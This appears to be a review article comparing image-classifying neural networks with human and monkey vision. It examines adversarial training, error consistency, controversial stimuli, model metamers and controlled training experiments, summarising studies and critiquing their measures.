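Large training sets had made networks about as robust as people, which raised the question of whether people also owe their robustness to having seen so many things. If so, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged four to 15, nine adults and five networks. They made the experiment a game in which each child chose a character, such as a spy or a safari guide, and trained its recognition skills. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the child then pointed to one of 16 categories on a sheet.

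Children aged four to six were less accurate than adults, but their accuracy fell by about the same proportion as the distortion increased. Much of the gap came from a few categories. For example, children recognised 36 percent of undistorted clocks, compared with 97 percent for adults, but did almost as well as adults on cars and airplanes.

Huber and colleagues then computed error consistency for pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white. It averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between networks and people. Four-year-olds tend to fail on the same noisy pictures as adults. Agreement between people grew as the noise got stronger. On pictures without noise, agreement between networks and people was no better than chance.

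These networks also agreed little with one another. Their error consistency peaked at an average of 0.18, far below what Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann had found two years earlier. This is probably because the 2020 networks had all trained on the same 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, while Huber and colleagues deliberately chose networks with training sets of between 1.3 million and 3.6 billion pictures. The result fits the idea that networks trained on the same data tend to make the same errors, although the five networks also differed widely in accuracy.

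The study has some weaknesses as a measure of the gap. To avoid discouraging the children, Huber and colleagues used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, so the test leaves out pictures that people can't recognise but networks might. Children could also stop whenever they liked, and some pairs of observers had as few as 20 pictures in common, so the averages are more reliable than the score of any one pair.

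The team also made a rough estimate of how many pictures people and networks had seen. If every eye movement to a new point counts as a new picture, a teenager of 13 to 15 has seen about 780 million. SWAG, the network closest to these teenagers in robustness, had processed 7.2 billion pictures in training, counting repeats. This method strongly favours the networks, since consecutive glances mostly show the same scene. People and networks can therefore reach similar accuracy on distorted pictures after very different amounts of experience, which is another reason to doubt that they do so in the same way.

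### What adversarial training changes

Adversarially trained networks looked like good candidates for human-like vision because people are not fooled by the tiny changes that these networks learn to resist. The 2021 comparison included five versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training. Shape bias rose with each increase in strength, but accuracy on randomly degraded pictures fell. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50 percent.

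In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) tested more networks on the same 17 datasets and covered both common kinds of adversarial training, which differ in how they limit the attacker. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall size of the change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel, so the attacker can alter all of them slightly.

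With the ℓ2 limit, ResNet-18's mean accuracy on the altered images fell from 51.0 to 47.6 percent, but its error consistency with people rose from 0.186 to 0.228. Whether the intervention worked therefore depends on the measure. Both averages hide considerable variation among the individual datasets.

| Images | Standard ResNet-18 (% correct) | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 (% correct) | People (% correct) |
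|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | 19.6 | 44.3 | 77.6 |
| Silhouettes | 41.9 | 61.3 | 75.3 |
| Edge drawings | 18.1 | 27.5 | 87.1 |
| Sketches | 59.0 | 51.1 | 91.6 |
| Rotated pictures | 68.4 | 55.2 | 84.5 |
| Uniform noise | 34.2 | 20.8 | 55.4 |
| Low contrast | 71.9 | 27.5 | 66.1 |

Accuracy rose on six of the 17 datasets and fell on eleven. Most changes were moderate, but a very large loss on low-contrast pictures accounts for nearly all of the fall in the mean. Over the other 16 datasets, mean accuracy hardly changed (49.7 percent before adversarial training, 49.5 after). Whether adversarial training appears to harm this network's robustness therefore depends on whether the benchmark includes low-contrast pictures. For a system that must drive in fog, that loss matters far more than the average suggests, while for one that needs to recognise outlines, the result is good.

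The rise in error consistency is also hard to interpret. Adversarial training moved ResNet-18's accuracy closer to people's on cue-conflict images and silhouettes, which raised the maximum possible error consistency. For a person of average accuracy, that maximum rose from 0.13 to 0.37 on cue-conflict images and from 0.38 to 0.68 on silhouettes. Gavrikov and colleagues report error consistency only as an average over all the datasets, so it is unclear whether the trained network makes more human-like errors or has mainly gained accuracy on datasets where it used to be far behind people.

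ResNet-50 and XCiT-S12 showed the same pattern as ResNet-18. With the ℓ2 limit, ResNet-50's mean accuracy fell from 54.5 to 53.0 percent and its error consistency rose from 0.179 to 0.239. With the ℓ∞ limit, the mean accuracy of XCiT-S12, a transformer, fell from 68.9 to 60.6 percent and its error consistency rose from 0.195 to 0.241. Its accuracy on high-pass images fell from 70 to 37 percent, compared with 46 percent for people.

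Gavrikov and colleagues explain these results in terms of spatial frequency. Fine detail, such as fur or grain, changes rapidly from pixel to pixel and so has a high spatial frequency, while an object's broad outline has a low one. Attacks tend to exploit fine detail, so a network trained to withstand them learns to rely less on it and more on overall shape. This would explain the gains on cue-conflict images, where the texture is misleading.

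The mix of frequencies in the training images helps explain the losses in accuracy. An attacked picture has almost the same mix as the original, because the attacker may change it only slightly. Adversarial training therefore trains the network even more on ordinary mixes of frequencies and not at all on unusual ones. Plots of the frequencies in each dataset showed that low-contrast, high-pass, rotated and noisy pictures all differed clearly from ordinary photographs, and accuracy fell on all of them.

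The explanation fits the data only partly. Low-pass pictures also have an unusual mix of frequencies, yet two of the three convolutional networks trained with the ℓ2 limit did slightly better on them. False-colour pictures have a nearly normal mix, but ResNet-18 still lost eight points on them, perhaps because it had become worse at recognising pictures in general. Accuracy on stylised pictures rose in the convolutional networks and fell in the transformer. Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms are probably involved. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training networks on pictures with altered frequencies and checking whether the losses disappear.

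### Comparing graded decisions with those of monkeys

Error consistency uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, so it ignores how certain the network was. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used the network's internal activity instead. For a task such as telling cats from dogs, a simple classifier finds the direction in that activity that best separates the two classes. Each picture's position along this direction, called the decision variable, shows how strongly the activity favours "cat" over "dog". The same procedure works on recordings from a brain.

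Decision variable correlation measures how closely two systems agree on where the same pictures fall relative to the boundary between two classes. Qian and colleagues compute it separately for each class in each pair of classes, then average the results. Two networks that both place most cats on the correct side of the boundary can have the same accuracy, but their correlation is high only if the cats that one places close to the boundary are also the ones that the other places close to it. Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation, so the team splits each set of neurons or network units in half and uses the agreement between the halves to correct for it.

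The biological reference was two macaques. Other researchers had recorded about 100 neurons per animal in visual areas V4 and IT while the monkeys looked at 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. The correlation between the monkeys and 43 standard ImageNet networks averaged 0.29, and it tended to be lower for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy.

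Nine adversarially trained networks averaged 0.27 with the monkeys, so the intervention did not make them more brain-like. They averaged 0.69 with each other, more than the two monkeys did. Adversarial training seems to push networks of different designs towards a common solution, but not the one the monkeys' brains use. Thirteen networks trained on much larger sets of pictures averaged 0.24 with the monkeys, so the extra pictures did not help either.

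These findings conflict with the rise in error consistency that Gavrikov and colleagues reported and with the benefits of large training sets in the 2021 comparison. However, those studies compare the final answers of networks and people on distorted pictures, while these findings come from comparing internal activity in networks and monkeys on undistorted ones. The monkeys were not choosing between categories, and Qian and colleagues warn against extending their results to people. An intervention could change a network's errors on silhouettes without changing how it internally arranges ordinary pictures of cats and dogs.

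Qian and colleagues see error consistency itself as a further reason for the conflict. Besides the effect of unequal accuracies, they point to the averaging of probabilities that converts a network's 1,000 ImageNet classes into the experiments' 16 categories. On edge drawings, they found that this averaging makes networks choose some categories far too often. Two networks that favour the same categories will get many of the same pictures right and wrong, which raises their error consistency even if they have little else in common.

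When the team replaced the averaging with a classifier trained on the networks' internal activity, the high agreement between networks fell to more ordinary levels, which casts doubt on the most surprising finding of 2020. But the classifier learns from some of the edge drawings before it is tested on the rest, while the people and the original networks had no such practice. It therefore measures what information a network contains about edge drawings, whereas the older method measures how the network responds to them without prior training on them.

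### Confusions that run in one direction

Neither error consistency nor decision variable correlation depends on which wrong answer a model gives. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) compared the wrong answers of people and networks, focusing on the direction of confusions. A confusion is asymmetric if, for example, a network often mistakes bears for dogs but rarely mistakes dogs for bears. Psychologists have long known of such asymmetries in people, who judge an ellipse to be more similar to a circle than a circle is to an ellipse.

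Caglar and colleagues describe the asymmetry with two numbers, breadth and strength. Breadth is the share of class pairs in which one direction of confusion is more common than the other. Strength is the average difference between the two directions across those pairs. Suppose a person and two networks each see 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 bears.

| | Person | Standard network | Noise-trained network |
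|---|---|---|---|
| Cats called dogs | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Dogs called cats | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Cats called bears | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Bears called cats | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Dogs called bears | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Bears called dogs | 9 | 27 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Breadth | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Strength | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Overall asymmetry | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.41 |

The person's confusions are lopsided in all three pairs, by 4, 3 and 2 pictures in 100, so breadth is 3/3 and strength is 0.03. The standard network has the same accuracy, but only its bears and dogs are lopsided, by 25 pictures in 100. The last row combines both properties in one score:

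overall asymmetry = √(sum of squared differences between the two directions / sum of squared error rates)

The upper sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction. The score is 0 if every confusion is equally common in both directions and about 1.41 if every confusion occurs in only one direction. In this example, the noise-trained network gets almost the same score as the person, although the person's asymmetries involve all the pairs and the network's involve only one.

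Caglar and colleagues applied these measures to the 2018 experiment behind the benchmark's twelve graded datasets, with about 83,000 human answers. The measures work even though different people saw different pictures, because a table of confusions only needs the classes. As in the example, people's asymmetries were broad and weak (breadth 0.712, strength 0.042), while networks' were narrower and more than three times as strong (0.535 and 0.141).

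A typical network's wrong answers fall mostly in a few classes, which depend on the distortion. ResNet-152 mistook many different objects for dogs or keyboards in noisy images, and for bottles, chairs or clocks in high-pass filtered ones. People's errors were spread more evenly across classes, and their most common wrong answer changed less between distortions.

The experiment also included networks trained on distorted images. Networks trained on a single kind of distortion, or on a mixture of noise types, matched people on the overall score but not on both of its components.

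| | Accuracy | Overall asymmetry | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.564 | 1.044 | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| Networks trained on a single distortion | 0.789 | 1.022 | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on noise mixtures | 0.775 | 1.007 | 0.583 | 0.025 |

According to Caglar and colleagues, this training makes networks narrow and weak instead of broad and weak, so they match the human score with a different pattern of confusions. Differences in accuracy may explain part of this result more simply. The noise-trained networks make about half as many errors as people, and a system that makes fewer errors has fewer confusions to spread over the pairs and smaller differences between directions. The overall score adjusts for the amount of error, but breadth and strength do not. A fairer comparison would distort the networks' images more strongly, until the networks made as many errors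 as people.

Breadth also depends on the number of answers, because a single extra answer in one direction is enough for a pair to count. The human tables combine several people's answers, and when the team reduced them to the number that one person gave, breadth fell from 0.712 to about 0.33, below the networks' average. Strength is more reliable, because every person the team examined individually had a strength between 0.024 and 0.043, while the standard networks and a third group of distortion-trained networks ranged from 0.121 to 0.154.

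The same problem affects their test of 15 newer models on the model-vs-human pictures. Several models that do well on error consistency, including CLIP, had an average breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people, but people gave about 308 answers per class and each model gave only 77. On the overall score, which depends less on the number of answers, the models were still clearly more asymmetric than people (1.302 against 0.882). So a model can fail on roughly the same pictures as people and still distribute its wrong answers differently.

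Qian and colleagues' criticism of the 16-category conversion applies here too. If averaging the probabilities makes networks choose some categories too often, errors will concentrate on those categories. Caglar and colleagues did not address this directly, but they tested three networks on corrupted pictures with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which require no conversion. Each class's errors were concentrated on the equivalent of 4 to 24 other classes, compared with about 46 in a simulated system with the same number of errors but weak, widely spread asymmetries. The conversion therefore cannot be the only cause of the concentration. Nobody has comparable human answers for 1,000 classes, so it is unknown whether people would be closer to 46.

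### Linking confusions to generalisation

Caglar and colleagues asked whether the pattern of confusions is also informative about how well a system copes as images get worse. They used rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much accuracy a system must lose when it can transmit less information. Here the "channel" is the person or network, its input is the true class, and its output is the answer. The rate is the amount of information, in bits, that the answers carry about the true classes. Distortion in this theory means the average penalty for errors, not damage to the images.

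The analysis starts from the table of confusions and works backwards to the costs. It assumes that the system uses its limited information efficiently and avoids expensive confusions more than cheap ones:

probability of answering y to a picture of x ∝ (overall frequency of answer y) × exp(−λ × cost of mistaking x for y)

If a network often mistakes bears for dogs, the loss inferred for that confusion is low. Once the losses are known, varying λ produces a curve showing how many errors the system would make with more or less information. Caglar and colleagues summarise the curve by its slope (how fast errors fall as information increases), its curvature (how unevenly they fall) and the area under it, which they call efficiency.

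At first sight, overall asymmetry was closely related to all three. In the largest group of distortion-trained networks, its correlation was −0.73 with efficiency, −0.57 with slope and 0.72 with curvature. Accuracy affects both asymmetry and the curves, however, and most of the links disappeared once the analysis took it into account:

- No link with curvature remained in any group of networks or in people.
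- One link with slope remained, in the networks trained on a single distortion, but it disappeared when the team used a narrower range of λ.
- For efficiency, only the link in the largest distortion-trained group remained, and it changed sign, so that more asymmetric networks were now slightly more efficient than others with the same accuracy.

The case for an effect independent of accuracy therefore rests mainly on simulations. Caglar and colleagues constructed artificial systems with either broad, weak asymmetries or strong ones directed at a few classes. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that larger asymmetries raised efficiency in the broad systems and lowered it in the concentrated ones in all 15 settings they tried. This shows that the arrangement of confusions can matter in principle, but it is not evidence that it does in real networks, particularly since the method could not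 recover the directional costs of the concentrated systems even in simulations where the true costs were known.

### Sixteen categories, few observers and a brief glance

Almost all of the human comparisons use the same 16 categories, which make the task manageable for people but hide mistakes within a category. A network that calls a spaniel a terrier is scored as correct, because both are dogs. An intervention could therefore make the network useless for telling breeds apart without changing any of its scores.

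The human data are also limited. The model-vs-human benchmark has few observers, and only three adults took part in each of Huber and colleagues' experiments. Caglar and colleagues had enough data on only five or six people to analyse them individually. Data from so few people can't establish how much human errors vary in general. Geirhos and colleagues also checked that every participant had normal or corrected vision, so their data can't show whether a model's errors resemble those of someone with poor eyesight.

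People saw each picture only briefly, so an intervention can raise a model's score by making it repeat mistakes that people would correct given another second to look. Matching those mistakes is the right goal for a scientist who models the first moments of vision, but a team that wants a model to stand in for a person reading a chart or studying a scan would need human answers collected without the time limit.

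## Tests on images made to expose differences

To tell two models apart, researchers need images on which the models behave differently. A benchmark of distorted photographs contains some of these images only by chance, because its designers chose the distortions without knowing where any two models would disagree. Some researchers therefore use the models to create images that expose disagreements, and then ask people what they see.

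### Why ordinary pictures separate models poorly

In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) gave the standard ImageNet test pictures to 11 very different models, including CLIP, an adversarially trained network and one trained on stylised pictures. On 46.0 percent of the pictures, almost all of the models were right, and on another 11.5 percent, almost all were wrong. Only the remaining 42.5 percent could reveal much about how the models differ.

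In a second group of 13 networks, the team varied one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the learning rate or the order of the training pictures. Error consistency was around 0.7 whatever they changed. When they removed the pictures that all the networks got right or all got wrong, error consistency dropped sharply, often almost to zero. Part of this drop comes from using the networks' own answers to choose which pictures to remove. With only two networks, this would leave only the pictures that one got right and the other got wrong. The effect is weaker with 13 networks, but the near-zero values probably still exaggerate how independent the networks are.

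### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed making pictures on which two models confidently disagree. Suppose model A should see a 7 and model B a 3. Each model gives every digit its own probability, so it could also report both digits or neither. The score to maximise is the smallest of four numbers:

controversy = min(A's probability of 7, 1 − A's probability of 3, B's probability of 3, 1 − B's probability of 7)

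If A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.10 to 3, while B gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.05 to 7, the four numbers are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, and the score is the minimum, 0.80. Golan and colleagues accepted pictures that scored at least 0.75. Using the minimum prevents one very confident model from making up for an uncertain one.

The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score, so anything recognisable in the final image must come from the models. If the search started from a real digit, people might recognise what was left of it and appear to agree with a model that had contributed nothing to the picture.

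Nobody has to know the correct answer during the search. A person's answer to the resulting picture counts against at least one of the two models, since it cannot match both, and it may match neither. In a Q&A from the Zuckerman Institute, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says his group usually finds that all the current models are wrong.

The first experiment used nine models of handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary ones, and the team correlated their ratings with the models' probabilities. People mostly saw no digit in pictures shaped by two standard classifiers. When one of the two was a network adversarially trained with the ℓ2 limit, traces of a digit appeared, and people tended to classify the picture as that network did.

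A generative model predicted people's ratings best. Such a model learns what pictures of each class look like, whereas a standard classifier learns only to tell the classes apart. The ℓ2-trained network was in the next-best group, but the standard classifiers and a network trained with the ℓ∞ limit did significantly worse.

The second experiment tested 60 people and seven models that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes. A hybrid of classifier and generative model matched people's judgements best, followed by the two adversarially trained networks and then the standard ones. On the controversial pictures alone, the adversarially trained networks did not differ significantly from the hybrid. This is evidence that adversarial training brings a model closer to people, but no model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

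The ranking of the models also depended on the type of image. On ordinary digits, the generative model that ranked first overall predicted people's ratings less well than the standard classifiers did. On ordinary photographs, the best model was a standard network pretrained on ImageNet. Controversial images test how a model generalises to unfamiliar input, and a model can generalise in a human-like way without being the best match for people on familiar input.

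Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, measured what the method adds by comparing six networks with the same architecture but different training. They had 864 people order pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. On randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted people's orderings. On the same number of pairs optimised to make the networks disagree, two of the networks predicted the orderings clearly worse than the other four.

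With photorealistic faces, a random sample was enough to show, without optimisation, that one network was better than the other five. When the computer-generated faces varied in pose, the optimised pairs widened the gaps between networks but did not reverse any significant difference found with the random pairs. Controversial pictures changed the ranking with the digits, but they therefore do not always do so.

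### Model metamers

Another test uses model metamers and needs only one model. A model metamer is an artificial picture that produces nearly the same activity inside a model as a particular photograph. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded a network's activity at a chosen stage while it processed a photograph, for example of a bear. They then started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the activity at that stage matched. All later stages then match too, so the network classifies the result as a bear. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should see a bear too.

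People usually did not recognise the metamers. When they chose among 16 categories, their accuracy was close to chance on metamers from the last stages of ten networks with standard training. Many of these pictures looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on stylised pictures, which raises shape bias, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

Feather and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture with and without adversarial training, and people recognised the metamers of the adversarially trained networks significantly more often. Training on random pixel changes of the same size did not produce the same benefit. This control makes the experiment stronger evidence about the intervention than a comparison of unrelated models would be. However, metamers from the last stages of the adversarially trained networks were still harder to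 recognise than photographs.

More robust models did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more easily than those of the other.

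Robustness and recognisable metamers are different requirements. A robust model gives the same answer when a picture changes in ways people do not notice. A model's metamers are recognisable only if any change that leaves its activity the same also leaves the object visible to people. A model could meet the first requirement and still fail to use much of the information people rely on. The metamer test can also mislead, since a model that passed every picture on unchanged would have perfect metamers without being able to recognise any objects.

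Metamers that people could not recognise were mostly unrecognisable to other networks too. Much of what a network wrongly ignores is therefore specific to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these errors.

Studies of brain responses also give some support to adversarial training. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, reported that adversarial robustness improved predictions across the human auditory cortex. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, found that tiny changes to a picture could greatly alter most networks' predictions of brain responses, and that only robust networks responded to such changes in a brain-like way. Qian and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit in their comparison with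 monkeys.

### Four robust classifiers against each other

By 2026, there was good evidence that adversarial training makes networks behave more like people, but little evidence of how much the best robust networks still differed from them. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues examined this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, which lets an attacker change each pixel by up to about 1.6 percent of the brightness range.

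Adjusting an image pixel by pixel to make robust networks disagree about it often produces a picture in which people recognise nothing. A classifier that confidently labels such a picture differs from a person, but classifiers are trained to tell categories such as lions and race cars apart, not to judge whether a picture contains an object. Reznik and colleagues therefore wanted pictures that people could categorise, to test where classifiers place the boundaries between categories.

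They therefore searched through the inputs of BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusted 130 numbers, of which 128 control the picture's appearance and two control the mix of the two target classes. In each round, the algorithm tried 22 lists, scored the pictures they produced and moved towards the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. If the first classifier should see class A and the second class B, the quantity to minimise is:

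loss = −log(first classifier's probability of A) − log(second classifier's probability of B)

If the first classifier gives a picture a 0.9 probability of being a lion and the second gives it a 0.8 probability of being a race car, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. If the second probability is only 0.1, the loss is 2.41. The search needs only the classifiers' output probabilities, so it would also work on a commercial model whose users can see nothing else.

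The four classifiers form six pairs, and eight classes (two birds or amphibians, two mammals and four vehicles) give 56 ordered pairs of targets. For each combination of classifier pair and target pair, the team ran the search at least eight times and kept the three pictures with the highest controversy, which is the smaller of the two target probabilities. This gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

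Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so ten people saw each one. They chose between the two target classes, without a time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. A classifier's choice was whichever of the two classes it scored higher. The first comparison tested each classifier only on the images made to expose differences between it and another classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy on attacked photographs (%) | Match with people's choices (%) |
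|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2 | 51.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 49.3 |

None of the four differed significantly from the 50 percent expected by chance. The participants were not guessing. A person's choice matched the majority vote of the other nine 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, depending on which classifier's pictures they were judging. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched their choice only 45.3 to 54.5 percent of the time.

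### Whether the method guarantees a result near chance

The four classifiers' scores have to average about 50 percent, whatever people answer. The two classifiers behind each picture choose opposite classes, so a person's choice must match exactly one of them, and each classifier was involved in half of the pictures. The scores in the table average exactly 50.0.

The same arithmetic applies to the checks on consensus and confidence. When all ten people agree on a picture, one of the two classifiers matches all of them and the other matches none. So agreement cannot rise for all four classifiers on pictures where people were unanimous or felt certain. These checks can only show whether one classifier does better than the others.

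Reznik and colleagues reply that an individual classifier could still have scored well. They simulated participants who chose as one classifier would, with enough randomness to match the real level of agreement between people. That classifier matched 85.5 to 87.9 percent of the simulated choices on its own pictures. The real result therefore shows that none of the four classifiers is close to a correct model of the average person.

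But the simulation gives only one classifier human-like preferences. If one scores 87 percent, the other three must average about 38 percent, so the test could never have shown all four to be good. If each classifier agreed with people on 99 of every 100 ordinary pictures, and their errors fell on different pictures, the search would collect those errors. People would then side with each classifier about half the time, and all four would again score near 50 percent. The result proves that a search can find confident, clearly un-human answers from these classifiers, but it does not measure how common those answers are.

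A score that uses confidence is less constrained, because a classifier can be more confident on the pictures where people agree with it. On a scale from −1 to 1, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102, both significantly above zero, while the scores of the two transformers were not. This suggests a weak correspondence that the simple match rate does not capture.

### Classifiers that the search did not target

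The more informative comparison tests each classifier on images designed to make two of the others disagree. Nothing forces these scores towards 50 percent, and they ranged from 64.6 to 72.0 percent. As with metamers, many of the errors the search found were specific to the classifier it targeted.

The team then tested another 17 robust classifiers from the RobustBench ranking. On average, these matched an individual person's choice 67.3 percent of the time, and the best reached 73.2 percent. Two people matched each other 81.3 percent of the time. Because none of the 17 were used to generate or select the pictures, the average gap of 14 points is better evidence of a general difference from people than the chance-level scores are.

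The exact size of the gap depends on how the team chose the pictures. Two robust classifiers had disagreed on each picture, and other robust classifiers may share some of their weaknesses, but nobody had searched for pictures on which people disagree. Repeating the experiment on BigGAN pictures that weren't selected by a search would show how much of the gap remains. The forced choice also matters, because one of the 17 might have chosen a third class if the test had allowed it.

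Within this group, agreement with people was not significantly correlated with accuracy on clean pictures, accuracy under attack or model size (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With 17 models, a correlation would have to be around 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate link remains possible. Still, the result fits the metamer experiments, in which differences in robustness among adversarially trained models did not reliably predict recognisability either.

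### Closer to people, but not close

These findings are compatible with the earlier evidence for adversarial training. Golan and colleagues and Feather and colleagues found that robust networks were closer to people than standard networks were, while Reznik and colleagues found that a considerable gap between robust networks and people remained. The earlier experiments had also found that robust networks fell short of human performance. The rise in error consistency that Gavrikov and colleagues reported is also compatible with a remaining gap.

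Adversarial training covers only very small changes to each training photograph, which may explain why the trained networks still differ from people. It does not directly constrain how a network categorises pictures further from those photographs, such as one halfway between a lion and a race car. People categorise many of these pictures consistently, but a network can meet its training goal while categorising them quite differently.

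The experiment cannot show what adversarial training contributed, because it included no standard versions of the same classifiers. If an ordinary ResNet-101 matches people on 55 percent of these pictures, adversarial training helped a great deal, but if it matches them on 75 percent, the training did harm. The pictures and human answers are public, so anyone could test standard versions without recruiting participants.

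That would be a useful start, but not quite a fair comparison, because the search targeted the weaknesses of robust classifiers. A better experiment would also include pictures made so that two standard classifiers disagree, and pictures made so that each robust classifier disagrees with its standard twin. People's choices on the last kind would show directly which twin agrees better with them. Golan and colleagues compared robust and standard networks in this way on small images, although their networks also differed in architecture.

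### A battery of perceptual grouping tasks

Perception researchers have also found revealing pictures without optimisation, by spending decades designing ones that show Gestalt principles, the rules by which people group parts into wholes. The silhouette test that Athreya and Malladi used is one of a battery of four such tasks, published in August 2026, for which they reused human data from earlier experiments.

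| Task | Pictures | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a silhouette | 80 | Ten people's answers to each picture |
| Pick the odd one out of three coloured marks | 120 | Similarity judgments from 20 people |
| Count the colours in a scatterplot | 40 | A known human limit of roughly 6 to 12 colours |
| Pick the odd one out of three objects | 500 | The most common human choice |

The 45 models comprised 15 image networks trained in various ways, seven openly available models that answer questions about pictures, and 23 commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. On silhouettes, 34 models were more accurate than the human average of 71.9 percent. Thirty of those 34 had lower error consistency with people than people have with each other, typically about 78 percent as high.

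Accuracy was a poor predictor of which models these would be. In 37 percent of model pairs, the more accurate model had the lower error consistency. Athreya and Malladi contrast SigLIP and CLIP, two networks trained on captioned pictures. SigLIP classified 83.8 percent of the silhouettes correctly and had an error consistency of 0.365, while CLIP classified 75.0 percent correctly and had an error consistency of 0.453. SigLIP's higher accuracy does not require its error consistency to be this low, because a model that accurate could still reach about 0.66 with a person of average accuracy.

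The main finding rests on the silhouettes alone, because only they can show accuracy and agreement diverging in this way. In the two odd-one-out tasks, the correct answer is by definition the one people chose, so accuracy and agreement are the same. For the scatterplots, there are no human answers to individual pictures.

Different models did best on the other tasks. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, was the best of the 15 image networks at matching people's judgments of colour (70 percent) but only average on objects. CLIP was the best of the 15 on objects (50 percent) and unremarkable on colour. None of the seven open models did better on objects than a program that always picks the same position, which would score 39 percent.

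Comparisons between the image networks and the other models need some care. For silhouettes and scatterplots, Athreya and Malladi fitted a simple readout to each image network using separate example pictures, while the question-answering models received only an instruction. The battery has no adversarially trained network, so it cannot show whether adversarial training changes how a model groups what it sees.

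## Training experiments that compare one intervention with another

Most of the networks in the comparisons so far came from different teams, who trained them for different purposes. Two such networks usually differ in architecture, training pictures and training method, so any of these could cause a difference in their behaviour. To find out what an intervention does, researchers need to compare networks that differ only in that intervention.

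Using the same architecture for both training methods can reverse a conclusion. In 2021, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming found that a generative network predicted people's gloss judgements better than a classifier did, but the two networks also had different architectures. When Chang Ortega and colleagues trained a single architecture both ways, the classifier did better than the generative version.

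### What still varies in a controlled experiment

Suppose a team trains ResNet-50 on ImageNet twice, once normally and once adversarially, and only the adversarially trained network recognises silhouettes well. The two networks share an architecture and a set of photographs, so neither can explain the difference, but chance could. Training starts from random numbers and usually shows the pictures in random order, so two runs of the same recipe (two "seeds") produce slightly different networks. Measuring that variation requires repeated runs, and most of the experiments below used between one and three.

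Differences in training length can also distort a comparison. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) includes three versions of a network pretrained without labels. The versions pretrained for 100, 300 and 1,000 passes through the pictures have accuracies of 69.0, 72.8 and 74.6 percent, respectively. If a new method gets 300 passes and the old one 100, the new method could appear better only because of the extra passes.

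Training both methods for the same number of passes over the data isn't necessarily fair either, because computing the attacks makes each pass of adversarial training much longer. A team can match the number of passes or the computing time, but not both.

Tuning can also favour a new method. A team that tries dozens of settings for its own method but only one for the standard method will tend to find a good result partly by luck, especially if it chooses the settings using the same test it later reports.

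### Frequency trade-offs and the move to several measures

In 2019, in an early set of training experiments, Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and adding noise to the training pictures both made networks more accurate on corruptions that affect fine detail (high spatial frequencies) but less accurate on fog and low contrast, which mostly affect coarse structure. They proposed that both methods make a network depend more on low frequencies, which fog disturbs. The large loss on low-contrast pictures that Gavrikov and colleagues measured four years later fits this account.

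Later augmentation methods use more varied changes than noise alone. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues introduced PixMix in 2022, which mixes training photographs with fractals and other intricate patterns. They evaluated it on several safety measures at once, including robustness to corruptions and attacks, calibration, and the detection of anomalous inputs, because methods that improve one of these often worsen another. They reported gains over ordinary training across these measures.

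### One architecture under 56 training recipes

Krumpl and colleagues tested how training affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which is a different task from classifying altered pictures accurately. A network trained only on the ImageNet classes has no correct label for a picture of something else, so it should flag the picture instead of naming it.

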